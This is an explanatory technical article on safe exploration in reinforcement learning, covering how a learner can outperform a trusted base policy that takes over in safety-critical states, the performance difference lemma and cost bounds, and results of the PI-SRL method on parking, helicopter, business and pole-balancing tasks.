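# Learning to outperform a safe base policy while following it in safety-critical states

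## The problem and the parts of a solution

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, receives a score for each result, and shifts towards actions that score well. Some actions will be bad, which hardly matters in a simulator, but with a real robot, turbine or car one bad action can break something or hurt someone. Researchers call the problem of learning without such accidents safe exploration. One approach starts from a controller that already does the job safely but not very well. A second controller learns to do the job better, and the first keeps or takes back control wherever a mistake could cause serious harm.

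Parking a car is a simple case. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a car that rolls at a constant one metre per second towards a garage, with an obstacle in between. The controller can only steer, which it does twice a second. It loses 0.1 points for each step and 1 point for hitting a wall or the obstacle, and it gains up to 10 points for ending up in the middle of the garage. The controller they designed by hand takes the long way round the obstacle, hits nothing, and averages 4.75 points a trial.

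A shorter route runs past the other side of the obstacle, and every half-second saved is worth 0.1 points. The learner has to find that route by varying the steering it already knows, and some variations end in the obstacle. With wide variations, it found the shorter route within about 100 trials and had dropped the old one by trial 200. Over 500 trials it averaged 3,053 points in total, about 6.1 per trial, and 78.8 collisions. With variations a hundred times smaller, it hit nothing but scored barely more than the controller it had started from. Ideally, the learner would get the higher score without the collisions.

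### States, rewards and costs

Researchers usually write such a task down as a Markov decision process. The state *s* is the situation at one step: for the car, its position and heading. The action *a* is what the controller does there. The world then moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(s′|s,a) and pays a reward r(s,a). A policy π is a rule for acting, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action *a* in state *s*. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: at γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward one can expect from there on:

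V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in *s* and following π.

Averaging V^π(s) over the possible starting states gives J(π), the policy's expected return. Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from *s* when the first action is *a* and π chooses all the later ones. The advantage of *a*, A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), is how much better or worse it is to take *a* first than to follow π from the start. Exploration means taking actions that do not look best on present knowledge, to find out what they do.

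In the parking task, a collision lowers the return by as much as ten extra steps and also loses the parking bonus. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons not to rely on raising such a penalty. First, too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, too large a one can stop the controller learning anything, and no designer can work out the right size from a safety requirement before training starts. Second, even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not keep the training itself safe. They prefer to measure harm separately, with a cost c(s,a) that might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Here C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs under a policy π, and *d* is the safety budget, the largest C(π) that the designer allows.

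### Two policies and a rule for switching

The base policy, μ, is an existing policy that people trust to do the task safely, though not well. García and Fernández require that it can give safe demonstrations, that in unfamiliar states it can advise actions that make harm less likely and lead back to familiar states, and that its performance is far from optimal. The last condition is needed because otherwise there would be nothing to learn. Such policies are not rare. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, note that an industrial plant often has a basic controller already, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) likewise starts from a default policy that past experience has shown to keep risk under control, though it may be far from the best.

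The learner, π, is the policy in training, whose purpose is to earn more reward than μ. What actually runs is the combined policy, π′. In its simplest form it depends on a set K of safety-critical states:

π′(s) = μ(s) if *s* is in K, and π(s) otherwise.

A state is safety-critical if a wrong action there can lead to serious harm that the base policy would probably avoid. The handover must happen while the base policy can still avoid the harm, because a later handover gains nothing. Since the parking car cannot brake, K must begin far enough from the obstacle to leave room to steer clear.

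In a takeover, the base policy acts instead of the learner. The takeover rule is the test that decides this at each step, and the takeover rate is the share of steps on which the base policy acts. A quite crude rule depends only on the state. In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), the learner acts inside a region that the designer has marked out, and another controller acts outside it. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) also checks the action that the learner proposes. It allows the action if the probability of harm stays below a threshold when the fallback controller chooses every action after it, so the same position can be fine for one steering angle and critical for another. Many methods learn this kind of forecast from data, and the learned estimate is called a safety critic. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao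 and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical safety filter into a monitor that scores the safety margin, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that decides when and how the fallback acts. The monitor and the mechanism together make up the takeover rule.

Some fallbacks, called recovery policies, cannot do the task at all. For example, Daneshmand and colleagues use a controller that only brings a legged robot back to standing upright. Outperforming a recovery policy proves little, because a robot that only stands gets little reward on a walking task.

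### Three promises

A method of this kind may offer few harms during training, few harms after training, or more reward than the base policy earns. Any one of these can hold while another fails. Always running the base policy keeps harm low but earns no additional reward. The parking learner with wide variations earned more reward than the base policy even after collision penalties, but its training was not safe. A walking robot may fall many thousands of times while training in simulation and still walk steadily afterward.

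"After training" is also ambiguous, because the override may or may not still be running. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, remove the override at the end and require the learner to be safe alone. They note that some earlier methods gave the learner no way to become safe without the override, which is a problem if the override needs heavy computation that is available only during training. Daneshmand and colleagues leave the recovery policy in place, so they need the combined policy to be safe. A learner that does well under that arrangement might crash if the recovery policy is removed.

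Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's reward, its costs, and the average cost over the whole of training. The *SafeExplorer* results show why this problem also requires the reward that the base policy earns on the same task. On three simulated robots, the method had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer training falls than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its final reward was at least as high. For anyone who already has a recovery controller, this is strong evidence that the method reduces harm during training, at least in simulation. But because the comparison is with PPO, it doesn't show how much a learner can improve on a base policy that already does the task.

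Safety goals for training also differ in strictness. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) require the expected cost to stay within the budget in every training episode, and prove that their method achieves this with high probability under stated assumptions. Daneshmand and colleagues aim only to minimize falls, because they argue that without prior knowledge of how the robot moves, no method can guarantee safety at every step of training.

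### Imitation, demonstrations and spending limits

One could also use imitation, which trains a policy to copy the base policy, but the base policy's ability limits the copy. When García and Fernández cloned a hand-made controller for balancing a pole on a cart, the controller averaged 9,292 points an episode and the copy averaged 9,230.

Demonstrations can instead serve as a starting point from which ordinary trial and error continues. In their later survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) distinguish this use from deriving a whole policy from demonstrations and from having a teacher give advice while the learner explores. Starting from demonstrations spares the learner much aimless and dangerous exploration. It does not protect the exploration that follows, because the learner meets states that the demonstrations do not cover as soon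 as it departs from them. A base policy that the learner can query still supplies an action in those states. That action may not be the best one, or even a correct one, but García and Fernández require only that it be safer than a random action.

Constrained reinforcement learning is the most common formal approach to safety, and it needs no base policy at all. It adds costs to the Markov decision process, which makes it a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form:

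maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Goodall and Belardinelli object that this limits harm only in expectation. Without discounting, a budget of 0.1 allows a cost of 1 in every tenth episode or a cost of 100 in every thousandth. The objection is weaker where harm can happen only once. Wagener and colleagues show that if entering an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and effectively ends the episode, the expected cost is a (discounted) probability of failure, so the budget caps that probability directly. A designer who wants no violation at any step needs a stricter constraint, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that people often enforce such constraints with an external filter.

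The more serious trouble comes during learning. A popular way to solve a CMDP is to train on the reward minus a weighted cost, r − λc, and to adjust the weight as training goes on:

λ ← λ + α(C(π) − d), where α is a small step size and λ never drops below zero.

λ rises when the policy exceeds the limit on harm, which increases the penalty for harm, and falls when the policy stays below the limit. So unless λ starts high enough, the correction comes only after the policy has exceeded the limit. Wagener and colleagues say that methods of this type eventually produce a safe policy but don't guarantee safety during training. Other constrained methods try to keep every intermediate policy within the limit, but they need more computation.

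A CMDP defines what counts as safe enough, and a base policy is one way to meet that standard while learning. Wendl and colleagues use the two together.

### Origins and names

Control engineers had paired a high-performance controller with a simple trusted one well before this, in a design called the Simplex architecture. Hans and colleagues, several of them at Siemens, set out the scheme for reinforcement learning in 2008 with gas turbines in mind. In their version, a "safety function" rates an action before the controller takes it, and a "backup policy" returns the plant to safe states. García and Fernández published the conference paper *Safe reinforcement learning in high-risk tasks through policy improvement* (2011) under their full surnames, Garcia Polo and Fernandez Rebollo. The journal article with the parking car first appeared in 2012, and its method explores in small steps around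 the base policy's behavior.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, brought the idea to a wider AI safety readership. Under the heading "Trusted Policy Oversight", it suggests limiting exploration to actions from which a trusted policy could recover. For example, an aircraft may dive towards the ground as long as it can pull out in time. A related suggestion is to build a baseline policy from demonstrations and limit how far exploration strays from it. Another is to let a learner act freely where even its worst action is recoverable, for example when flying a quadcopter high above the ground.

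The paper's two-sentence passage on trusted policies assumes both a trusted policy and a model of the environment, which is needed to predict whether the dive is still recoverable. The paper also explains why a hand-written list of dangers is not enough in general. A rule that makes a helicopter climb whenever it is too near the ground works because the designers know that danger beforehand. According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone could list every way a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could fail.

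Each group of researchers has named the parts afresh. A dash marks a part for which the work has no settled name.

| Work | Base policy or other fallback | Learner | Combined policy | Takeover rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans and colleagues | backup policy | agent | — | safety function |
| García and Fernández | baseline behavior, teacher | case-based policy | — | risk function |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | trusted policy | agent | — | — |
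| Wagener and colleagues | backup policy | agent's policy | shielded policy | intervention rule |
| Wendl and colleagues | policy prior, safe prior | policy | — | online cost tracking |
| *Conformal Policy Control* | safe policy | optimized policy | — | — |
| Cao and colleagues | fallback policy, safety prior | learning-based policy | safety-filtered policy | safety monitor and intervention mechanism |
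| Daneshmand and colleagues | recovery policy | main policy | mixed policy | safe region |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | backup policy | task policy | shielded policy | probabilistic safe set |

The term "backup policy" can refer to quite different things. For Hans and colleagues, it may be a controller that has run the plant for years. Goodall and Belardinelli train theirs alongside the task policy, so there is no reason to trust it at the start of training unless they already know how the environment behaves.

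## How much can be gained and how much risk is added

Suppose a designer trusts the base policy and knows its return, J(μ), and its harm, C(μ), from its record. Before training a learner, the designer wants to know how much return and how much harm a combined policy could add. One equation, now called the performance difference lemma, covers both. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proved it for any two policies.

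### The performance difference lemma

The derivation starts from the advantage of a single action. Taking action *a* in state *s* pays a reward *r* and leads to a new state *s′*, from which the base policy can expect V^μ(s′). So, averaging over the states that may come next,

A^μ(s,a) = E[ r + γV^μ(s′) ] − V^μ(s).

Now let the combined policy π′ run from a starting state s₀, and add up the advantages of its actions, discounting later ones as usual. Over three steps the sum is, on average,

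[r₀ + γV^μ(s₁) − V^μ(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV^μ(s₂) − V^μ(s₁)] + γ²[r₂ + γV^μ(s₃) − V^μ(s₂)].

Most of this cancels. The term γV^μ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²V^μ(s₂). What remains is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ − V^μ(s₀) + γ³V^μ(s₃).

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) writes out the same cancellation for any number of steps. The leftover term is multiplied by a power of γ that grows with the number of steps, so it goes to zero if rewards are bounded. That leaves the discounted reward that π′ collects minus the discounted reward μ would be expected to collect from the same starting state. Averaged over runs and starting states, the discounted advantages therefore sum to exactly J(π′) − J(μ).

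It remains to turn a sum over time into an average over states. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Let d^π′(s) be the share of that total weight that falls on steps π′ spends in state *s*:

d^π′(s) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

Then

J(π′) = J(μ) + 1/(1−γ) × E[ A^μ(s,a) ], with *s* drawn from d^π′ and *a* from π′.

The combined policy's value is the base policy's value plus 1/(1−γ) times the average advantage of the combined policy's actions. The advantages are relative to the base policy, but the average is over the states that the combined policy visits.

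On steps where the base policy acts, the average advantage is zero, because V^μ(s) is simply the average of Q^μ(s,a) over the base policy's own choices. With a set K of safety-critical states, the gain reduces to

J(π′) − J(μ) = 1/(1−γ) × E[ 1(s not in K) × Σₐ π(a|s) A^μ(s,a) ],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Wagener and colleagues show that takeovers also contribute zero when the rule checks the proposed action as well as the state. All of the gain, and all of the loss, comes from steps on which the learner acts.

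### The same sum for harm

The same derivation holds if *r* is a cost instead of a reward. The combined policy's expected cost is then the base policy's expected cost, C(μ), plus 1/(1−γ) times the average cost advantage of the combined policy's actions. An action's cost advantage is the future cost it adds if the base policy takes over afterwards.

This gives a takeover rule its safety guarantee. Suppose the rule lets the learner act only where its action adds at most η to the expected future cost. Then

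C(π′) ≤ C(μ) + η/(1−γ).

With η = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, the total added cost is at most 0.01. If an accident has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, that is at most one extra accident per hundred runs, with later accidents counting slightly less. The limit holds for any learner, even an untrained one, because the rule applies to every action the learner proposes. Wagener and colleagues require the base policy to be safe only from the starting states.

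A designer can also calculate the largest permissible η from the safety budget *d*, as (1−γ)(d − C(μ)). If the base policy has an expected cost of 0.001 and the budget is 0.005, each departure may add at most 0.00004 when γ = 0.99. Longer tasks need stricter thresholds. At γ = 0.999, an allowance of 0.0001 per step permits a total of 0.1, ten times as much as at γ = 0.99.

These figures assume that the rule uses the true cost advantages, but in practice it uses estimates. The lemma still helps because it also holds with an arbitrary function in place of V^μ, as *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) proves. Wagener and colleagues use this general form to work out how much cost estimation errors can add. If each estimate of future cost may be wrong by 0.0001, and the threshold is also 0.0001, their theorem allows an added cost of about 0.03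 instead of 0.01, so small errors at each step can matter more than the threshold.

The combined policy's reward has a similar floor. If the learner acts only where its average advantage is at least −ε, the combined policy can lose at most ε/(1−γ), multiplied by the share of steps on which the learner acts. For example, at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, a learner that acts on a fifth of the steps can lose at most 2 points of return. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) give a floor of this form in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, but their takeover rate gives more weight to steps where the two policies differ more. The floor holds for true values, so a guarantee based on a limited number of trial runs must also account for statistical error.

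### A robot on a floor and a ledge

An invented example shows how gain and risk combine. A robot has to cross an open floor and then a narrow ledge. The base policy needs 10 steps for the floor and 8 for the ledge, and falls off the ledge in 0.1% of runs. The learner needs 6 steps for the floor and 4 for the ledge, but falls off the ledge in 3% of runs. Neither falls while crossing the floor. Each step reduces the reward by one point, and a fall counts as a cost of 1. For simplicity, a fall does not change the step count.

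If the base policy takes over at the ledge, the combined policy needs 6 + 8 = 14 steps and falls in 0.1% of runs. It is four steps faster than the base policy and just as safe.

| What runs | Average steps | Falls per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 18 | 10 |
| Learner alone | 10 | 300 |
| Combined policy, rule always right | 14 | 10 |
| Combined policy, rule misses the ledge in 5% of runs | 13.8 | 24.5 |
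| Combined policy, rule wrongly flags the floor in half the runs | 16 | 10 |

The lemma gives the same totals. Runs this short don't need discounting, so we can use the version for episodes of fixed length, which adds up the advantages and is covered in *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023). A robot that arrives early waits without penalty until the episode ends. Each of the learner's six steps on the floor covers as much ground as 10/6 base steps, so its advantage is 10/6 − 1, or about 0.67, and the six advantages add up to 4. The ledge adds nothing because the base policy acts there.

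When the rule fails to detect the ledge, the learner also controls the crossing, and its risk of falling there is 2.9 percentage points higher than the base policy's. If this happens in 5% of runs, the overall fall rate rises by 0.145 percentage points (5% of 2.9) to 0.245%, nearly two and a half times the base policy's rate. To keep the fall rate at or below 0.2%, the rule could miss the ledge in no more than about 3.4% of runs.

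Misses also make the robot slightly faster, because the learner crosses the ledge in half the time. A designer who looked only at the reward would mistake them for an improvement. When the rule wrongly flags the floor, the base policy crosses it safely in ten steps, four more than the learner would need. If this false alarm happens in half the runs, the average rises from 14 steps to 16, and half the gain is lost. A more cautious threshold usually makes the robot safer by reducing misses, but lowers its reward by causing more false alarms.

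The example assumes that the learner hands over the robot in a state from which the base policy does as well as usual. Suppose instead that the learner runs the robot across the floor and reaches the ledge so fast that the base policy falls in 1% of runs. Every fall happens while the base policy is acting, but in the lemma the extra 0.9 percentage points count against the learner's last steps on the floor, because those steps brought the robot to a state from which even the base policy does badly. A rule based only on the robot's position would not prevent this, but one that estimates each action's risk of leading to a fall could, by making the learner slow down or hand over earlier.

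### The cap on improvement

The learner could save eight steps in all, but four of them are on the ledge. Further training can bring the combined policy below 14 steps only by making the learner faster on the floor. Even if the learner crossed the floor instantly, the base policy would still take 8 steps on the ledge. A designer can find that limit before any training by checking the base policy's logs for how much time it spends in safety-critical states. If the base policy loses most of its time there, a learner that must follow it in those states can improve on it only a little.

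When the best behavior involves safety-critical states, the base policy's skill limits how much can be gained. Wagener and colleagues' performance guarantee weakens similarly, in proportion to how often their rule would override the best policy.

A badly chosen rule for when the base policy takes over can limit the learner's gains more than safety requires. Xue and colleagues describe a car stuck behind a slow vehicle, where the learner would overtake and the base policy would keep following. If the base policy takes control whenever the two disagree, the car never overtakes, even when it would be safe. Their alternative rule compares expected returns and lets the learner act differently as long as its action is not much worse by the base policy's value estimate. In their driving simulator, learners trained with this rule outperformed the medium and weak base policies, while those trained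 with a disagreement rule stayed near the base policy's level.

More takeovers bring the combined policy closer to the base policy, which limits both gains and losses. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, prove for a lane-changing car that the combined policy's return must lie in a band around the base policy's return, and that the band narrows from above and below as takeovers increase. This shows the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size, because the band's width grows with 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at the discount factor they use. With the five actions in their simulation, the band rules out no possible return unless the base policy has control about 99.4% of the time, by their weighted measure. Huang and colleagues do not present the result as a guarantee of improvement or safety.

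Better risk estimates can recover some of the reward lost to false alarms. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restricts a learner using an upper limit on the true risk in each state. The closer that limit is to the true risk, the closer the learner can come to the best return that any safe policy could earn. In the example, the robot would no longer mistake floor for ledge. The four steps on the ledge itself would still be out of reach unless the learner became safer there.

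### States that the base policy rarely visits

The lemma averages advantages over the states the combined policy visits, which are unknown before training. The available data come from the base policy, and averaging over its states instead works well for small changes. Kakade and Langford show that if a new policy replaces the old one on only a small fraction α of steps, the gain is proportional to the average advantage in the old policy's states, apart from an error of order α².

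For larger changes the shortcut can be badly wrong. Suppose that the base policy in the invented example avoids the ledge by taking a long way round, on which it never falls. A learner turns onto the ledge, and no takeover follows. The cost advantage of that turn is calculated as if the base policy took every later step, and the base policy would fall in only 0.1% of crossings. But the learner, not the base policy, crosses the ledge, and it falls in 3% of crossings. The estimate is 30 times too low because it averages over the base policy's usual states, which leaves out the 2.9 percentage points of risk added by the learner's actions on the ledge.

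Gains can disappear in the same way. Suppose a faster route starts behind a door that the base policy never uses. Walking to the door looks like a waste, because the base policy would then turn back. The benefit comes only after several steps in a row that the base policy would not take. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch", where advantages can be small in the states the current policy visits and large in those the best policy would visit.

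Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, put a limit on the error. They keep the average over the old policy's states and subtract a correction from each state's advantage:

(2γε/(1−γ)) × D(s).

Here D(s) measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in state *s*, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. ε is now the size of the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. For costs, the matching correction is added instead of subtracted.

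At γ = 0.99, the factor 2γ/(1−γ) is 198. If the policies differ by just 1% on average, the correction is nearly twice ε, which is larger than any possible average advantage, so the formula cannot confirm a gain. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is large when γ is close to 1, and their practical algorithm replaces it with a limit on how far each update may move the policy. This limit suits a policy that improves in many small steps, with fresh data after each one, but it is much less useful for predicting what a very different learner will do.

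The other remedy is to collect data from a wider range of states. Kakade and Langford start runs from a chosen spread of states, let the current policy run for a random time, take one random action, and then let the policy continue. They use the returns to estimate how good the action was. In the worst case, with five actions, their inequality requires about 1.8 million runs to estimate an average advantage to within 1% of the largest possible value, with 95% confidence. The random actions also add risk, since a single one on a ledge may cause a fall. The procedure is therefore best kept to a simulator, or to states where the base policy can recover from any action.

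Xue and colleagues use a milder version. They add random noise to the base policy's actions while collecting data, which takes it somewhat beyond its usual states, and train several value estimates on that data. When the estimates disagree strongly, the base policy takes over, because disagreement suggests that the system has reached a state with too little data. Some takeovers will be unnecessary, and the base policy won't take over in a state where all the estimates make the same mistake.

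## Starting from demonstrations and exploring around them

So far we have taken the base policy as given, with its return and record of harm known. Someone has to build it, and how they build it determines how much anyone can know about its safety.

### Where a base policy comes from

An engineer can write a safe base policy by hand, which is easier because it need not perform well. García and Shafie (2020), in *Teaching a humanoid robot to walk faster through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a basic set of walking parameters for a humanoid robot is not so hard to find, but tuning them for speed can make the robot fall. People trust a hand-written controller because of its record, which covers only the states it reached while in control. A learner may hand over control in other states, as in the example of the robot that reached the ledge too fast.

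Recorded demonstrations of a task, whether by a person or a machine, leave many states uncovered. They also often contain only successes, so they don't show which small deviations would have ended in an accident.

Unlike copying, training on stored data estimates which actions led to good results, and it can produce a policy better than the one that generated the data. The estimates are least reliable for actions missing from the data. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes the usual remedy of lowering the estimated value of these actions. This discourages the policy from choosing them, but it does not prove that the policy is safe once it runs.

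García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why learning in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, is not always enough: some tasks have no simulator, and a policy that is safe in simulation may perform far worse on the real machine, with possibly catastrophic results. Wendl and colleagues use both stored data and simulators as sources.

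### Why a copy drifts

Even if every demonstration is safe, a copy of the demonstrator may not be. Suppose the copy is a table of states and the actions the base policy took in them. In a new state, the copy finds the nearest stored state and repeats its action. The two states are never quite the same, so the action is slightly off, and the next state is a little further from anything in the table. That makes the next action worse. Eventually the copy reaches a region far from every stored state, where it still repeats the action from the nearest one.

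García and Fernández tried this with a simulated helicopter that has to hover in wind for 6,000 steps. They stored all 600,000 cases from 100 recorded flights, but the copy still crashed continually. On the pole-balancing task, a copy built the same way usually let the pole fall or ran the cart off the track. But in the parking task and a business simulator, storing every case worked about as well as a more careful method.

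Task length may explain much of this difference. Suppose a copy has a 0.1% chance at each step of leaving the demonstrated region and cannot get back. It would leave in about 5% of 52-step business episodes and in more than 99% of 6,000-step hovering episodes.

Adding more recordings improves the copy only slowly, because the same controller mostly revisits the same states. The copy needs correct actions in the states that its own mistakes lead to, and a base policy that can still be queried can provide them.

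*Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations* (Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan, 2021) measured how often a policy copied from demonstrations needs the expert's help. In a small grid world, a taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. The copied policy followed the demonstrations where it could and called the expert in every other state. After 150 demonstrated trips, it still needed the expert in 60% of test trips.

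Their remedy, RECO, uses the recorded demonstrations to find a way back to a state where the taxi has a demonstration to follow. If no demonstration covers the taxi's square for its current passenger and destination, one with a different passenger may have crossed the same square. The passenger doesn't affect how the taxi moves, so the taxi can reuse those moves to get back. RECO ignores the irrelevant variables, builds a model of movement from the recordings and computes the shortest way back. With about 80 demonstrated trips, it came close to the expert's score and made almost no calls.

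The designer has to know which variables are irrelevant. In the taxi world, the designer can ignore the passenger but not either of the taxi's two coordinates, because there are walls. The benefit also depends on gaps in the demonstrations. In a second navigation task, the recovery policy helped when the expert had left part of the space uncovered. When the demonstrations started from random positions across the space, the plain copy performed close to the expert after about 1,000 of them, and the recovery policy gave no noticeable advantage.

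### How PI-SRL works

The parking results at the start came from a method called PI-SRL, short for Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning. It keeps the base policy on call throughout. Each stored case holds a state, an action and an estimate of the state's value: (sᵢ, aᵢ, V(sᵢ)). A state *s* is "known" if some stored state lies within a distance θ of it:

minᵢ d(s, sᵢ) ≤ θ,

where *d* is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. Any other state is "unknown". This test is the takeover rule: the learner acts in known states and the base policy acts in unknown ones.

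PI-SRL first builds a copy of the base policy, starting with no stored cases. In a known state, it repeats the action from the nearest case. In an unknown state, the base policy acts, and that state and action become a new case. The base policy chooses every action at first, but almost none after 40 to 50 parking trials. New cases accumulate in the states the copy strays into, which are the ones simple recording misses. For the helicopter, a limit of 49,735 cases was enough, less than a tenth of the number that had failed before. The copy flew without crashing and averaged −85,130 points a flight, compared with −78,036 for the base policy.

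The second stage tries to improve on the copy. PI-SRL runs the copy for a while and averages the returns that follow each stored state, which gives V(s). Each episode then goes as follows:

1. In a known state, the learner takes the stored action *a* plus random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. In an unknown state, the base policy acts, and it keeps control until the system is back in a known state.
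3. When the episode ends, PI-SRL compares its total reward with the best episode so far. If the total is more than 5% worse, the episode changes nothing.
4. If the episode passes, PI-SRL computes δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) for each known state. Where δ is positive, the noisy action replaces the stored one, and V(s) rises by a fraction of δ.
5. Each unknown state in the episode becomes a new case, with the base policy's action and the return that followed it.
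6. If there are now too many cases, PI-SRL deletes the ones it has used least.

The temporal-difference error δ is a one-sample estimate of the action's advantage, so each value is partly due to chance. Because PI-SRL responds only to positive values, one lucky reward can lead it to replace a good action with a worse one. García and Fernández describe this kind of update as risk-seeking.

The 5% filter keeps the learner from learning from bad flights and those that end in a crash. If the best flight so far scored −13,940, a new one must score above −14,637 to be used. The filter applies only after a flight, so it does not prevent crashes.

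To set θ, the designer runs the base policy once and takes the average distance between one state and the next:

θ = [d(s₁,s₂) + d(s₂,s₃) + … + d(sₙ₋₁,sₙ)] / (n − 1).

"Known" therefore means within about one typical step of a stored state. If θ is too large, the learner experiments in states where the base policy should have control. The limit on the number of cases also comes from the base policy, and allows one case for each step of a run, plus more where repeated runs spread out by more than θ.

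There is no formula for choosing σ. García and Fernández propose starting at 0.0000009 and raising it until the policy is good enough or the amount of damage is high. On a real machine, the second condition means causing that damage to find the limit. A good value for one task is also useless for another. Of the values they tried, 0.00009 earned the most reward for balancing the pole, 0.09 for parking and 90 for the business simulator. Their method also lacks a proved bound on the probability that a new task policy violates a safety property, which *SPoRt* (2025) aims to provide.

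### Results on four tasks

García and Fernández ran each setting ten times and averaged. Failures are collisions, crashes or bankruptcies.

| Task | σ | Total reward | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, 500 trials | 0.0009 | slightly above the copy's | 0 |
| | 0.09 | 3,053.37 | 78.8 |
| | 0.9 | lower than at 0.09 | many more |
| Helicopter, 5,000 flights | 0.0009 | −180.1 million | 0 |
| | 0.009 | −75.7 million | few |
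| Business, 100 episodes | 9 | lower than at 90 | 0 |
| | 90 | 6,693.58 | few |
| | 900 | lower than at 90 | more |

In the parking task, the setting with the highest reward improved on the hand-made controller's reward by about 29%, but led to a collision in about one trial in six.

In the helicopter task, learning with σ = 0.0009 caused no crashes in training. The total reward was −180.1 million over 5,000 flights, or about −36,000 a flight, which is less than half the base policy's penalty of −78,036. García and Fernández call this performance weak because the reward was much higher at σ = 0.009, but it is the most useful result in the paper for anyone who can't risk losing a helicopter.

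The task helps because the copy already hovered well inside the limits that define a crash, so small variations on it could do somewhat worse without crashing. A crash means drifting more than 20 metres from the target, moving faster than 5 metres a second along any axis, or turning or tilting too far.

An evolutionary method that won a helicopter competition in 2009 earned slightly more than PI-SRL at its best, −71.3 million, but had significantly more crashes. Its crashes all came early in training, while PI-SRL's came later, so a crash-free start is poor evidence that the rest of training will be crash-free.

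In the business simulator, the learner sets ten quantities, such as price and advertising, and competes with five hand-coded companies. It goes bankrupt if its losses exceed 10% of its net assets. The base policy made an average profit of 5.24 million euros an episode, and the copy made 4.02 million, 23% less. A learner that explores too cautiously could therefore earn less than the base policy it copied. The highest total, 6,693.58, has no stated unit, so it can't be compared with the base policy's profit.

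In pole balancing, the risk of failure can fall during training. The reward favours an upright pole and a centred cart, so the known states gradually contracted towards that position and away from the limits. The riskier runs had 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the remaining 8,000, so the failure rate fell by more than half.

García and Fernández also started the helicopter's second stage from worse policies. PI-SRL still reached near-optimal hovering when it started from a policy that crashed occasionally, though it crashed more while learning. It improved somewhat and then stopped improving when the initial policy crashed on nearly every flight. When they started from a near-optimal policy, performance did not get worse and seemed to improve slightly.

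### Unfamiliar and dangerous are different things

PI-SRL treats unfamiliar states as dangerous and familiar ones as safe. Unfamiliar states are often safe, but treating them as dangerous rarely does much harm. The shorter parking route, for example, was unfamiliar at the start and turned out to be safe. When the agent reaches an unfamiliar state, the base policy acts for a while, which reduces the reward somewhat, and the state becomes known if the episode goes well.

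PI-SRL adds noise only in known states, and without noise the parking car hit nothing, so the 78.8 collisions at σ = 0.09 came from exploration in states that the rule had classed as safe. The noise produced new actions in familiar states, and the rule does not check actions. The early failures in pole balancing had a similar cause, because some known states lay right next to the limits. García and Fernández acknowledge that the algorithm would often explore into failure if the known and failure regions share an edge. They suggest a mechanism for detecting known states that can lead directly to an error.

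The distance between states can be misleading. The method works only if nearby states call for similar actions and similar actions in similar states have similar effects. Near the corner of an obstacle, a few centimetres can separate a clean pass from a collision. Straight-line distance also combines the differences in every variable, so two states can count as close even though they differ in the one variable that matters, such as speed.

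A state can also be familiar while the machine has changed. García and Fernández built the parking copy with random steering noise of standard deviation 0.1. They then raised the noise to 0.3 and set σ to zero, so that the learner added no exploration of its own. The car hit the wall repeatedly, and at still higher noise it collided in every trial, even though the base policy was available throughout. García and Fernández give no collision count for the base policy alone at the higher noise, so the cause could have been the copy, the base policy or a late handover. Whatever the cause, avoiding collisions at one noise level did not ensure avoiding them at another.

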